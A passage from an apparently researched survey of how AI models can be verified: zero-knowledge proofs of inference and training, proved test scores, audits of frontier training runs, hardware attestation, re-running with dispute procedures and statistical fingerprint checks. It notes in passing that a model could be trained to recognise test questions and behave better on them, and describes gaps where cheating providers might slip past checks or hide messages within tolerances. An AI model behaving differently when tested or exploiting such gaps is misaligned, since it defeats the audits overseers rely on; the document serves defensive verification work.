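Commercial services usually put the provider's instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the customer's text. The model's answer depends on both, so the proof has to cover both. A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret can commit to it and leave the prompt itself in the witness. The customer then learns that some fixed text came first, but not what it was. A provider could therefore secretly instruct a shopping assistant to recommend one brand and still supply a valid proof for every recommendation. A long system prompt could also fill FlashProve's window, leaving no room for the customer's text.

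A *tokenizer* is the program that splits text into tokens. The same word can often be split in several ways, such as "un" + "believable" or "unbeliev" + "able", and a model may respond differently to each. If the provider chose the split, it could look for one that changed the answer. The customer's software should therefore split the text itself and check the proof against those tokens.

FlashProve's main test covers only a model that always picks its highest-scoring token. Most chat services choose each token partly at random, so their proofs would also have to cover the sampling settings and the random seed.

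Tools are programs a model can call while it works, such as a search engine. If a model searches for a share price, reads "41 dollars" and reports that figure, a proof can show that the model wrote the search request and gave this answer after reading "41 dollars". The proof can't show that the search engine returned "41 dollars", because the search engine is not part of the network, so the provider could have made up the result. To rule this out, the search engine would have to sign its response.

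### What a customer learns

Suppose a tenant asks whether a lease allows early termination and gets the reply "No" with a valid proof. The tenant then knows that the committed model ranks "No" first for exactly this input. If a trustworthy source has confirmed which model the commitment belongs to, the tenant also knows which model answered.

The model may still have misread the lease, and a slightly different wording of the question might have changed its answer.

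A missing proof is harder to interpret. The provider may have cheated, but the text may also have been too long for the proof system, or the served model may have rounded a number differently from the version used in the proof. For a failed check to be good evidence of cheating, the service has to make honest failures very rare.

### What people want to use it for

The most direct use is to catch substituted models. Many customers reach a model through a routing service, which passes requests to various providers. Constantin reports that these customers could use FlashProve to check that they got the model they paid for. The check works only if the customer gets the commitment from the model's developer or another trusted source, not from the router.

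Independent evaluators have a similar problem because, as Pogorelec points out, they can't confirm that the model they test is the model the public gets. An evaluator could publish the tested model's commitment alongside the results, and customers could ask for proofs that match it. A provider that changed even one weight after the evaluation would need a new commitment, so everyone could see that the results applied to an older version.

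Developers could also use proofs to detect attacks on their own servers. An attacker who altered replies on their way to customers couldn't produce valid proofs for them. Because the proofs arrive after the replies, they would help a developer discover an attack but not block the first harmful replies.

Regulators could use proofs to check that a company serves only approved models. Anthropic also suggests using proofs to enforce limits on the pace of AI development. A government might allow a company to use its chips for serving models but not for training stronger ones, and then ask for proofs of what the chips did. 孙 notes that the main weakness of this idea is that the company could still be training another model at the same time, since the proofs show only that the declared inference took place.

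The overhead also limits this use. Proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as prefill, so proving one GPU's prefill work from a month would keep another GPU busy for six years. A regulator would have to demand proofs for only a small random sample of the declared work.

Anthropic also proposes that, before releasing new code, a company could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens examining it without finding a flaw. At 39 reply tokens per second, the proof would take about seven hours on one H100. With the current window, the million tokens would have to be split into at least 977 separate short attempts, so the model couldn't follow one long line of reasoning. The company could also give the model unhelpful instructions and then truthfully prove that the model had found nothing, so anyone relying on the proof would need to see the prompts.

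Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

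## Proving how a model was trained and how it scores

A proof of inference shows that a reply came from the committed weights, but not how those weights were trained. Suppose a lender promised to train its credit model with privacy safeguards, and someone accuses it of leaving them out. The lender could prove that every decision came from the committed weights, but that wouldn't show whether it used the safeguards in training.

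Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined the kind of proof this lender needs. The trainer publishes a commitment c_M to the model and a commitment c_D to the dataset, and proves the claim:

there are a model M that matches c_M and a dataset D that matches c_D, with M = Train(D)

Train is a public procedure that includes the architecture, the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. M and D stay in the witness. The trainer can reuse c_M in later proofs of inference and c_D in proofs about the data.

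Garg and colleagues also suggest that a company accused of stealing a rival's model could use such a proof to show that it trained its own. This works only if the company also proves something about the training data, because a correctly executed training run on the rival model's replies can copy that model.

### One training step

In each training step, the forward pass computes the loss on a batch, the backward pass computes the *gradient* (the rate at which the loss changes with respect to each weight), and the optimizer updates the weights.

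The small network from earlier scores 3 on the input (10, 9). Suppose the correct score is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, which is 2. A step then runs as follows:

1. The loss changes with the score at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2.
2. The output weights 1 and −1 multiply h₁ = 11 and h₂ = 8, so their gradients are −2·11 = −22 and −2·8 = −16.
3. Multiplying −2 by the output weights carries the error back to the first layer, giving −2 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. ReLU leaves both unchanged because its inputs were positive. It would have replaced the error with 0 for a negative input.
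4. Multiplying these two errors by the inputs 10 and 9 gives the gradients of the first layer's weights, −20, −18, 20 and 18.
5. With a learning rate of 0.001, the optimizer subtracts a thousandth of each gradient. The first layer's weights change from 2, −1, −1 and 2 to 2.020, −0.982, −1.020 and 1.982, and the output weights become 1.022 and −0.984.

The new network scores about 4.10 on the same input, which is closer to 5.

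The prover commits to the new weights and proves each of these calculations with the methods used for inference: sum-check for the matrix products, lookups or range proofs for ReLU, and range proofs for rounding the updated weights. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one to carry the errors back and one to compute the gradients, so a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same batch.

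Large models usually use Adam, a more complicated optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The prover then must also commit to these averages and prove a square root and a division for every weight.

### Linking the steps

A verifier could check a separate proof for each step and make sure that every step starts from the weights the previous one produced. For a run of a million steps, it would have to check a million proofs. *Recursive proofs* avoid this. The proof for step t covers two claims:

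- The prover has a valid proof that t − 1 correct steps lead from the starting weights to the weights in the commitment c₍ₜ₋₁₎.
- One more correct step leads from those weights to the weights in cₜ.

To prove the first claim, the prover writes the verifier's checks as equations and adds them to the equations for the new step. The latest proof then covers the whole run, so the verifier can ignore the earlier ones.

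Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system called Kaizen that works this way. The trainer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance, and the size of the proof doesn't depend on it. They tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. An early version took 22 minutes per step, which was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs. Liang and colleagues give a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. The verifier checks a 1.63 MB proof in 130 milliseconds.

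At 882 seconds per step, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years. Even one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 16, would take 32 days. A trainer who saved the weights after every step could prove many steps at once on separate machines and merge the proofs, but proving a million steps would still take about 28 machine-years of computing.

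The system in *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, proves a single training step faster than Kaizen does. The paper reports less than a second per batch for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million parameters. Part of the gap may come from differences between the networks, because an image classifier like VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in the image and so does far more arithmetic per parameter. Kaizen's time also includes linking each proof to the earlier ones.

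### What different kinds of training cost to prove

Garg and colleagues built their own system for logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into a probability. They explain that a zkSNARK would be short but would take at least a thousand times as long to produce as the training itself. A proof made with *MPC-in-the-head* is fast to produce but as large as the computation. In this method, the prover splits its secret values into random shares, simulates several computers working on them together, and commits to a record of what each one did. The verifier then inspects a few of these records at random.

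Garg and colleagues combined the two methods. Training on their dataset of 262,144 records, each with 1,024 numbers, takes about one second. Proving the checks on the data took 3,690 seconds and proving the training took another 518, about 4,200 times as long in total as the training itself. This total excludes a preparation phase that they did not time. The trainer can reuse the data checks when training another model on the same records.

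For language models, researchers have proved that steps of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, were carried out correctly. In *zkLoRA*, a system they later renamed VeriLoRA, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains only two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are eight numbers wide, A and B together contain 65,536 weights, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

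Liao and colleagues proved the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving a step took 249 seconds on an A100 GPU and the commitments took another 554 seconds, for a total of over 13 minutes. The verifier needed under four seconds. Each step used only one training example, and the system doesn't merge its proofs. At this rate, proving fine-tuning on 1,000 examples would take about nine days and produce over 200 GB of commitments.

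*Differentially private* training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person, adds work to every step. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any longer than a limit C, adds them up, and adds random noise in proportion to C. The proof has to cover each of these operations and show that the trainer did not choose the noise to its own advantage, a problem discussed later under tampered randomness. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Confidential-DPproof that took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters and required the auditor to stay online the whole time.

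| System | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | Whole run | 70 minutes, plus preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | Whole private run | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | One step | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | One step with 16 images, linked to earlier steps | 882 seconds |
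| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, a language model | 13 billion, few of them trained | One step with one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |

The figures for Confidential-DPproof, ZkAudit and Kaizen come from Liang and colleagues, who copied them from the original papers because the code was not public.

### Checking the finished model against the data

For some kinds of model, the prover can avoid repeating the training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that banks often use to detect fraud. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. To grow a tree, the trainer repeatedly looks for the question that best separates the records, such as whether a customer's income is above 30,000.

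Proving that search directly would take a lot of computation because the prover would have to sort the records secretly at every branch. Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees instead. The prover runs every record through them to find where it ends up, adds up the error statistics at each branch, and shows that no other question would have scored better there. It can check all the trees in parallel because the finished model already contains the earlier trees' predictions.

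Passing all these checks gives the same guarantee as repeating the training. The version of XGBoost used makes no random choices, so a given dataset and settings can produce only one set of trees, and a model that passes must be that set.

With 100 trees, the proofs took between 19 and 53 minutes on a fast local network, using one processor thread. The number of records had little effect. A breast cancer dataset with 569 records took 19 minutes, and a credit card dataset with about 30,000 took 22 minutes. The main drawback is that the prover and verifier must exchange between 52 and 154 GB of data. The proof is also interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who takes part.

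Melissaris and colleagues also found a soundness gap in some earlier proofs of comparisons. A cheating prover could use the wrap-around trick described earlier for rescaling to reverse the result of a comparison, making a worse question appear to be the best one. They close this gap by using a prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1, which leaves the trick possible only when the two numbers are equal, and by adding a short check for that case.

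*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models whose loss is *convex*, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. The proof shows that the committed model is close to the optimum, at the bottom of the bowl, however the trainer got there. One way to bound the distance is to divide the size of the gradient by the smallest curvature of the bowl. If the gradient's size is 0.02 and the curvature is at least 2 everywhere, the model is within 0.01 of the optimum.

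The size of this statement doesn't depend on the number of training steps. It also removes much of the trainer's freedom to bias the model by choosing a convenient random seed, which was Tan and colleagues' main reason for developing it. But the loss of a deep neural network isn't convex and usually has many low points where the model behaves differently, so closeness to one of them is only weak evidence that the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

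### Proving a score

A buyer may not care how a model was trained as long as it performs well. Liang and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* serves this buyer. Despite its name, which stands for a proof of training, it proves only how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them.
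4. The trainer runs the committed model on the texts and proves the result.

This is the same order as in commit-sample-prove, so the trainer can't fit the model to the texts.

A language model's loss is usually the sum of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. A model that gave all three a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

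The differences that matter to an auditor can be large enough to measure this way. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, training a model further on biomedical text reduced its average loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could use such a drop to check a claim that a model had been adapted to medicine. The auditor couldn't tell from the low loss which data the trainer had used, or whether the trainer had taken someone else's medical model.

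The auditor can change the measure without changing most of the proof. It can test fairness by comparing the losses on texts about two groups of people. It can also test whether the model has memorized a particular document by asking for the loss on that document alone, since an unusually low loss may indicate memorization.

Liang and colleagues report proving times for 512 tokens of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes longer, about half an hour at 13 billion parameters by their measurements, but the trainer does it only once per model. The proof doesn't cover the training run, so the run's length doesn't affect these times.

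Liang and colleagues got these times by timing the main operations on made-up data of the right dimensions, estimating the times for some non-linear operations from curves, and adding up the results. A complete proof for a real model could take longer. Even so, 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model is about a seventh of the time Kaizen needs to prove one training step of a model over a thousand times smaller.

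#### Evaluations that customers can check

The auditor in *zkLLMPoT* takes part in the test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a test whose result anyone can check later. The provider runs its model on a test set, proves that the model produced each answer, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask for a proof of it and compare the hash in that proof with the published one. If they match, the answer came from the model that was scored.

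The provider has to decide how much of the test to reveal. If it publishes all the individual proofs, anyone can use them to compute other statistics and check, for example, whether a face recognition system with high overall accuracy does badly on women or on people with dark skin. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The provider can avoid this by instead publishing a single proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the accuracy is, say, 94%. Outsiders then see only the overall accuracy and can't use the individual results to look for weaknesses.

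Proving a model's test results was very slow in 2024. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove each answer from a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, but 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. Later systems make proving test results much more practical. At FlashProve's speed for batches of 24 requests, proving the results of a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU.

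South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the test set is public, for example, the provider may have trained on the questions.

#### Audits of the data and the model together

In ZkAudit, the trainer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data. An auditor can then ask the trainer to compute a function of the data and the model and prove the result. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, list checks for copyrighted material and for censorship among ZkAudit's uses. They report that it supports MobileNet v2 and a recommender system. An auditor could ask whether a recommender suppresses certain posts, for instance. A score alone couldn't settle a copyright question, because the answer depends on the training data.

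However, the trainer must also prove the training steps. At 328 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of MobileNet v2 would take 38 days.

Scaramuzza and colleagues see a role for such proofs under the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to provide evidence of compliance. They treat the proofs as evidence for a human auditor to assess, and consider full zero-knowledge proofs most suitable for audits on demand. They compare AI audits with the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests. A commitment stops a company from swapping models after the audit, but the company could still train a single model that recognizes test questions and behaves better on them.

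### Whether a better model was available

A proved score shows how good a model is, but a customer who paid for the best possible model may also want to know whether the trainer could have done better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues studied this question in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). Their verifier has some random examples of its own and wants to know whether a model h from a given class satisfies

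error(h) ≤ the lowest error of any model in the class + ε

Error here means error on the whole population that the examples come from, whereas Tan and colleagues measure the distance to the optimum for one committed dataset.

A verifier can measure the error of h with a modest number of examples. It is harder to show that nothing else in the class does much better, but an untrusted prover can help. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff, and the prover claims that a particular cutoff, with an error of 11%, is nearly the best. The prover points to two groups of applicants. People who earn under 20,000 and repay their loans make up 10% of all applicants, and people who earn over 50,000 and default make up another 10%. A cutoff of 20,000 or more wrongly rejects the whole first group, and a lower one wrongly approves the whole second group. Every cutoff therefore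 has an error of at least 10%, so the prover's is within one percentage point of the best. The verifier only has to estimate the cutoff's error and each group's share of applicants from its own examples, without searching for a cutoff itself.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues proved that verifying a model takes far less data than learning one for some classes of models, but nearly as much for at least one other class. The results concern simple mathematical classes, and nobody has a comparable method for large neural networks.

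### Scores on attacked inputs

An auditor could also ask for a proof of the model's score on images altered to fool it. Strong attacks use the model's gradients, which the auditor can't compute without the weights, so the provider would have to run the attack and prove that it did so correctly. An attack with 20 steps needs 20 forward and backward passes per image, or about 60 times the arithmetic of classifying the image once.

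The proved score would still be based on only some of the images that customers might send and only some of the ways to alter each image. The auditor can reduce the first problem by drawing more images at random. If a model withstands the attack on 60% of 1,000 random images, the rate for all images of that kind is probably within about three percentage points of 60%.

Testing more images doesn't help with the second problem, because an attacker looks for the worst alteration instead of picking one at random. The small network answers A on (10, 9). If a test uses (11, 9), (11, 10) and (10, 8), the scores are 6, 3 and 6, so the network answers A each time and the provider can prove a perfect result. But the test didn't include (9, 10), where the network answers B. For images, ruling out such points requires a robustness certificate.

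### Can anyone prove a frontier training run?

Governments most want to verify the largest training runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training for classifying a model as a systemic risk, but regulators rely on developers to report how much computing they used.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite two earlier analyses that considered zero-knowledge proofs promising in principle but impractical at this scale. In 2023, Shavit judged that the proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of training steps on models with billions of parameters. In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training and added that the proof would reveal the model's architecture. At that overhead, proving a training run that cost $100 million, roughly the price of training Llama 3.1 405B, would cost about $50 trillion.

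Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these judgements about existing systems, which convert the whole computation to finite-field arithmetic and prove all of it. In June 2026 they proposed recording the whole run but proving only small, randomly chosen parts. During training, the chips would hash six intermediate tables per layer at every step. An auditor could later pick a step, and the trainer would reload the saved weights, repeat the step and supply the values the auditor asked for. The trainer would keep the architecture in the witness and prove that these values match the recorded hashes and that a random selection of them follows from the others by the GPU's own rounding rules.

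Sampling makes the proof much smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proof needs about 90 equations for each floating-point multiplication and addition. Checking every entry of a single large matrix product from Llama 3.1 405B would take 50 trillion equations. Checking 4,605 random entries in that product and in each of the two related products in the backward pass would take 14 billion. The result is less certain, because sampling can miss a change that affects only a few entries (see the discussion of checks that need less computation).

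Proving even one sampled step would take about 26 trillion equations, which would keep 1,024 GPUs busy for roughly seven hours at the assumed speed. That estimate is for a 2,048-token piece of a batch, and a full batch in a frontier run is far larger. The scheme is practical only if the auditor challenges a small fraction of the steps.

The trainer's own costs would be between 2% and 10% of the training budget:

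| Cost to the trainer | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing weights from recent steps | under 0.1% |

The 500,000-fold estimate is the overhead of proving a whole run, while this lower one is mostly the overhead of making the run possible to check later, so both could be right. The disagreement is about whether a regulator needs a proof of every operation or can accept a record with spot checks.

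The lower figure is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. The overhead of making results repeatable comes from tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, not from a frontier run. It applies when each chip holds a share of the weights and the chips exchange these shares as needed. Large runs often also split individual matrix products between chips, and making that repeatable with current software would cut the communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss, but nobody has written it.

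#### What the record could enforce

The trainer could also commit to limits before the run, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Each step's proof would then carry a running total and show that

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t ≤ the limit

A company that had promised to stay below 10²⁵ operations could not produce a valid proof of compliance if it exceeded that limit. Similar commitments could cover the kind of training, or the share of the dataset that a public filter flags as dangerous. The company would run the filter on a random sample of records and prove the result, which would give only a statistical estimate of the share.

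After the trainer has committed to the dataset, the auditor would pick random entries from it and have the trainer prove the first step on them. This would tie the record to real hardware from the start.

#### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They list thirteen open problems and regard one as especially risky, which is that nobody has yet proved a backward pass in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, even for a language model with a million parameters. Kaizen and VeriLoRA prove backward passes for larger models, but in whole-number arithmetic. If the floating-point version had a fundamental obstacle, the whole protocol would need a new design.

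Hardware faults are another problem because even one looks the same as deliberate tampering. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's takes about 10 million GPU-hours, and at the error rates large operators have reported, chips would silently produce 100 to 1,000 wrong results in that time. An auditor who rejected every run with a mismatch could therefore reject honest trainers, but tolerating a few mismatches would give a dishonest trainer room to hide changes among the faults.

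The proposal also covers only *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token, and only the first and longest phase of training. Many leading models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, are mixture-of-experts models, for which the proof would also have to cover which experts the router chose for each token. After the first phase, developers usually train their models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The training data then depends on the model, so the trainer would have to prove how the model generated each answer and how it was scored. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers and the trainer doesn't have to prove how a separate scoring model was trained.

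## Cheaper checks: trusted hardware, re-running and sampling

Full proofs take too much computation for routine use, and nobody can yet produce one for a large training run. Other checks take less computation, but they replace part of the mathematical proof with trust in a chip or a second party, or leave a chance that some cheating goes unnoticed.

### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can then issue an *attestation*, a signed statement about which code it is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how this works for a customer who sends prompts to a language model:

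1. The provider publishes its source code. Anyone can build the program from it and hash the result to get a fingerprint.
2. The chip signs a certificate containing the fingerprint of the code it is running.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the code in the protected area can read it.

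Public logs can keep old certificates so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. The fingerprint covers only the code, so the code must check that the weights it loads match the published commitment. Otherwise the provider could run the expected code with a different model.

Attestation needs no separate proof for each reply and hides the prompt from the provider, but the customer has to trust the chip maker, the published code and the secrecy of the chips' signing keys. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that the protected mode slows the computation and that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Someone with that key could sign a certificate for any code.

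Several providers already sell this kind of private inference, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it. Miller describes two break-ins at such providers that year, neither of which required attackers to defeat the chip. One provider was running a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked as intended, but attackers exploited a flaw in the code inside the protected area. Volunteers who read that code months earlier had flagged only part of the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software involved. Customers can use an attestation to check which code is running, but someone still has to find out whether that code is safe.

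### Re-running with a dispute procedure

A client can also pay a second company to repeat the computation. If the two results differ, the client can find out who is wrong without running the whole computation a third time. Since both companies started from the same state, their computations must have diverged at some first step, and the client only needs to check that step.

In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, a client who distrusts a trainer calls in an auditor, who repeats the whole training run. The trainer and auditor each save a hash of the weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. Suppose there are eight saved states and their roots differ. They first compare their hashes for states 1 to 4, which match, and then their hashes for states 5 and 6, which differ. State 5 matches, so the dispute is about how the trainer got from state 5 to state 6. A judge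 with little computing power can repeat only that part of the run. A run with a million saved states would need about 20 comparisons.

#### Controlling the rounding

The procedure fails if rounding gives two honest parties different weights, as it usually does on different types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer, which removes most small differences. Some remain because the two parties' values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 0.12499998 and the other 0.12500003, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore logs the direction in which it rounded borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

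With this log, training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning GPT-2 each produced identical weights on three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A step for VGG-11 took 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for an early version of Kaizen. The main drawback is the size of the log. It takes about 20 MB per step for GPT-2, so 100,000 steps would fill 2 terabytes, although the auditor needs only about 20 of the entries in each step.

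The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose how to round borderline values. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this small freedom isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since every available choice still follows the agreed data and settings. They leave open exactly what a trainer could achieve this way.

#### A client as referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the referee's work further, so that the client can do it. The client gives the same task to two or more providers. If the providers disagree, they find the training step where they diverged, and then the first operation in that step on which they differ, such as one matrix product. The client repeats only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

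The providers can save their state at 20 points instead of after every step. They then find the interval that contains the dispute, repeat it while saving 20 more states, and so on. Repeating these intervals adds 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5%, to the original work. To get identical results on different GPUs, Arun and colleagues wrote versions of the common operations that always add numbers in the same order. These versions made a language model with about a billion parameters around 60% slower, so two providers together do about 3.2 times the normal work.

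If at least one provider is honest, the client gets the right result. If they all return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it, so the client should choose providers that are unlikely to collude. Every provider also needs the data and the weights, which rules out the method for a company that wants to keep its model secret from competitors.

#### Exact matches or a tolerance

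*TAO* (2025) allows for slight differences in results between machines. Its dispute procedure also narrows the disagreement to one operation, but then checks whether the difference exceeds a theoretical limit on rounding errors. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes, using error sizes measured on real hardware.

Researchers disagree about whether a tolerance is necessary. Cankaya considers inspections between rival states, where a cheater would use any tolerance to hide messages in a model's outputs or run undeclared work. Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance to exploit, and the operator only has to record its hardware, software and the size of each batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) in effect responds that customers often compare providers with different GPUs and software. It cites a test in which one large model, given the same prompt 1,000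 times with no random sampling, produced 80 different replies. An inspector who can demand full records should use exact matching, but an ordinary customer usually can't get those records.

### Fingerprints and statistical tests

A customer who wants to check replies from an open model can ask a third party to run it on the same text and compare intermediate values. Storing all these values would take too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the last layer's values for Llama-3.1-8B. The fingerprints for 1,024 tokens take up about 8 kB, compared with 18.78 MB for a FlashProve proof.

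The fingerprint uses only the 128 largest values, because rounding affects them least. Small values often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. The provider finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 values at their positions, and sends its coefficients, which take two bytes each. The checker runs the model, finds its own 128 largest values, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and compares the results with its own values. TOPLOC allows small differences, which it measures in three ways. One measure is the average difference in the digits, which has a limit of 10 and never exceeded 6.3 in honest runs on different GPUs.

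Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the reply, because the checker processes the whole text at once. In tests on thousands of replies, TOPLOC detected every change of model or prompt, such as a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement. Its tolerance is too wide to detect subtler changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold misses minor changes such as coarser rounding of the weights.

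A fingerprint also can't show which model wrote the text. It shows only that the advertised model produces these intermediate values when given the text. A cheaper model could have written the reply, and the provider could have run the advertised model on it afterwards. The provider would save less than by skipping the advertised model entirely, but would still save money because processing existing text takes much less computation than generating it.

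#### Tests with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many services pick a token by adding a random number to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total. If provider and checker share the random seed, they add the same numbers. Suppose the checker gets these totals:

| Candidate | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
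| seven | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| ten | 4.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| six | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The provider should have returned "seven". If it returned "ten", the gap is only 0.1, which may be due to rounding. If it returned "six", the gap is 2.8, which is hard to explain innocently. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones.

Honest providers matched the checker on over 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly separated the original 16-bit model from a version with 4-bit weights. Detecting that some intermediate values were stored in 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model, the basic test failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest comparison group included different GPUs. The test adds no work for the provider, and a customer can already test an open model by turning off random sampling and trying to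 reproduce its replies. A second version compares compressed intermediate values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it can't show how the provider chose the tokens.

#### Hidden check tokens

If the provider computes on encrypted prompts, the customer can hide test tokens in them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes inserting three extra tokens at random positions and comparing the model's scores for them with a precomputed table. The extra tokens don't influence the rest of the prompt. Rounding in honest runs shifted the scores by at most 10.91 in total, while even one step of fine-tuning shifted them by at least 471, so a threshold of 15 to 20 separates the two.

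The check covers only the hidden tokens, so a provider that skipped one other token would usually pass, although it would save very little work. Most of the overhead comes from the encrypted computation, which is far slower than ordinary inference.

### Committing to the whole run and opening random parts

Re-running, fingerprints and the seeded token test all require a second run of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the second run. The provider commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree, and the customer then picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each point on the path, the provider opens one value and all the weights and earlier values that feed into it, and the customer recomputes that value.

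On the input (10, 9), the small network from earlier computes h₁ = 11 and h₂ = 8, so the score is 3 and the answer is A. Suppose the server falsely claims that h₂ = 14, which changes the score to −3 and the answer to B. The customer checks the score first, and it matches the claimed values because 11 − 14 = −3. The path then continues to h₁ or h₂ at random. If it goes to h₁, which happens half the time, the check passes and the customer accepts the false answer. If it goes to h₂, the customer computes ReLU(−10 + 18) = 8 instead of 14 and rejects the answer.

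In a layer with N values, checking one path catches a single altered value with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 values, that is about a 0.02% chance of catching the error, whereas a full proof has only a one-in-billions chance of missing it.

The gain in speed is very large. For Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM on the same computer:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
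|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The method works much better against a server that runs a different model and reports its values honestly, because those values differ from the correct ones in many places. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which has very similar weights. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and every path they tested showed a difference. A real service would have to set its tolerance for rounding below such differences. They tried three ways of forging the values, and all failed, but this doesn't rule out better forgeries. For language models, they leave security against a server that can cheat in any way as an open problem.

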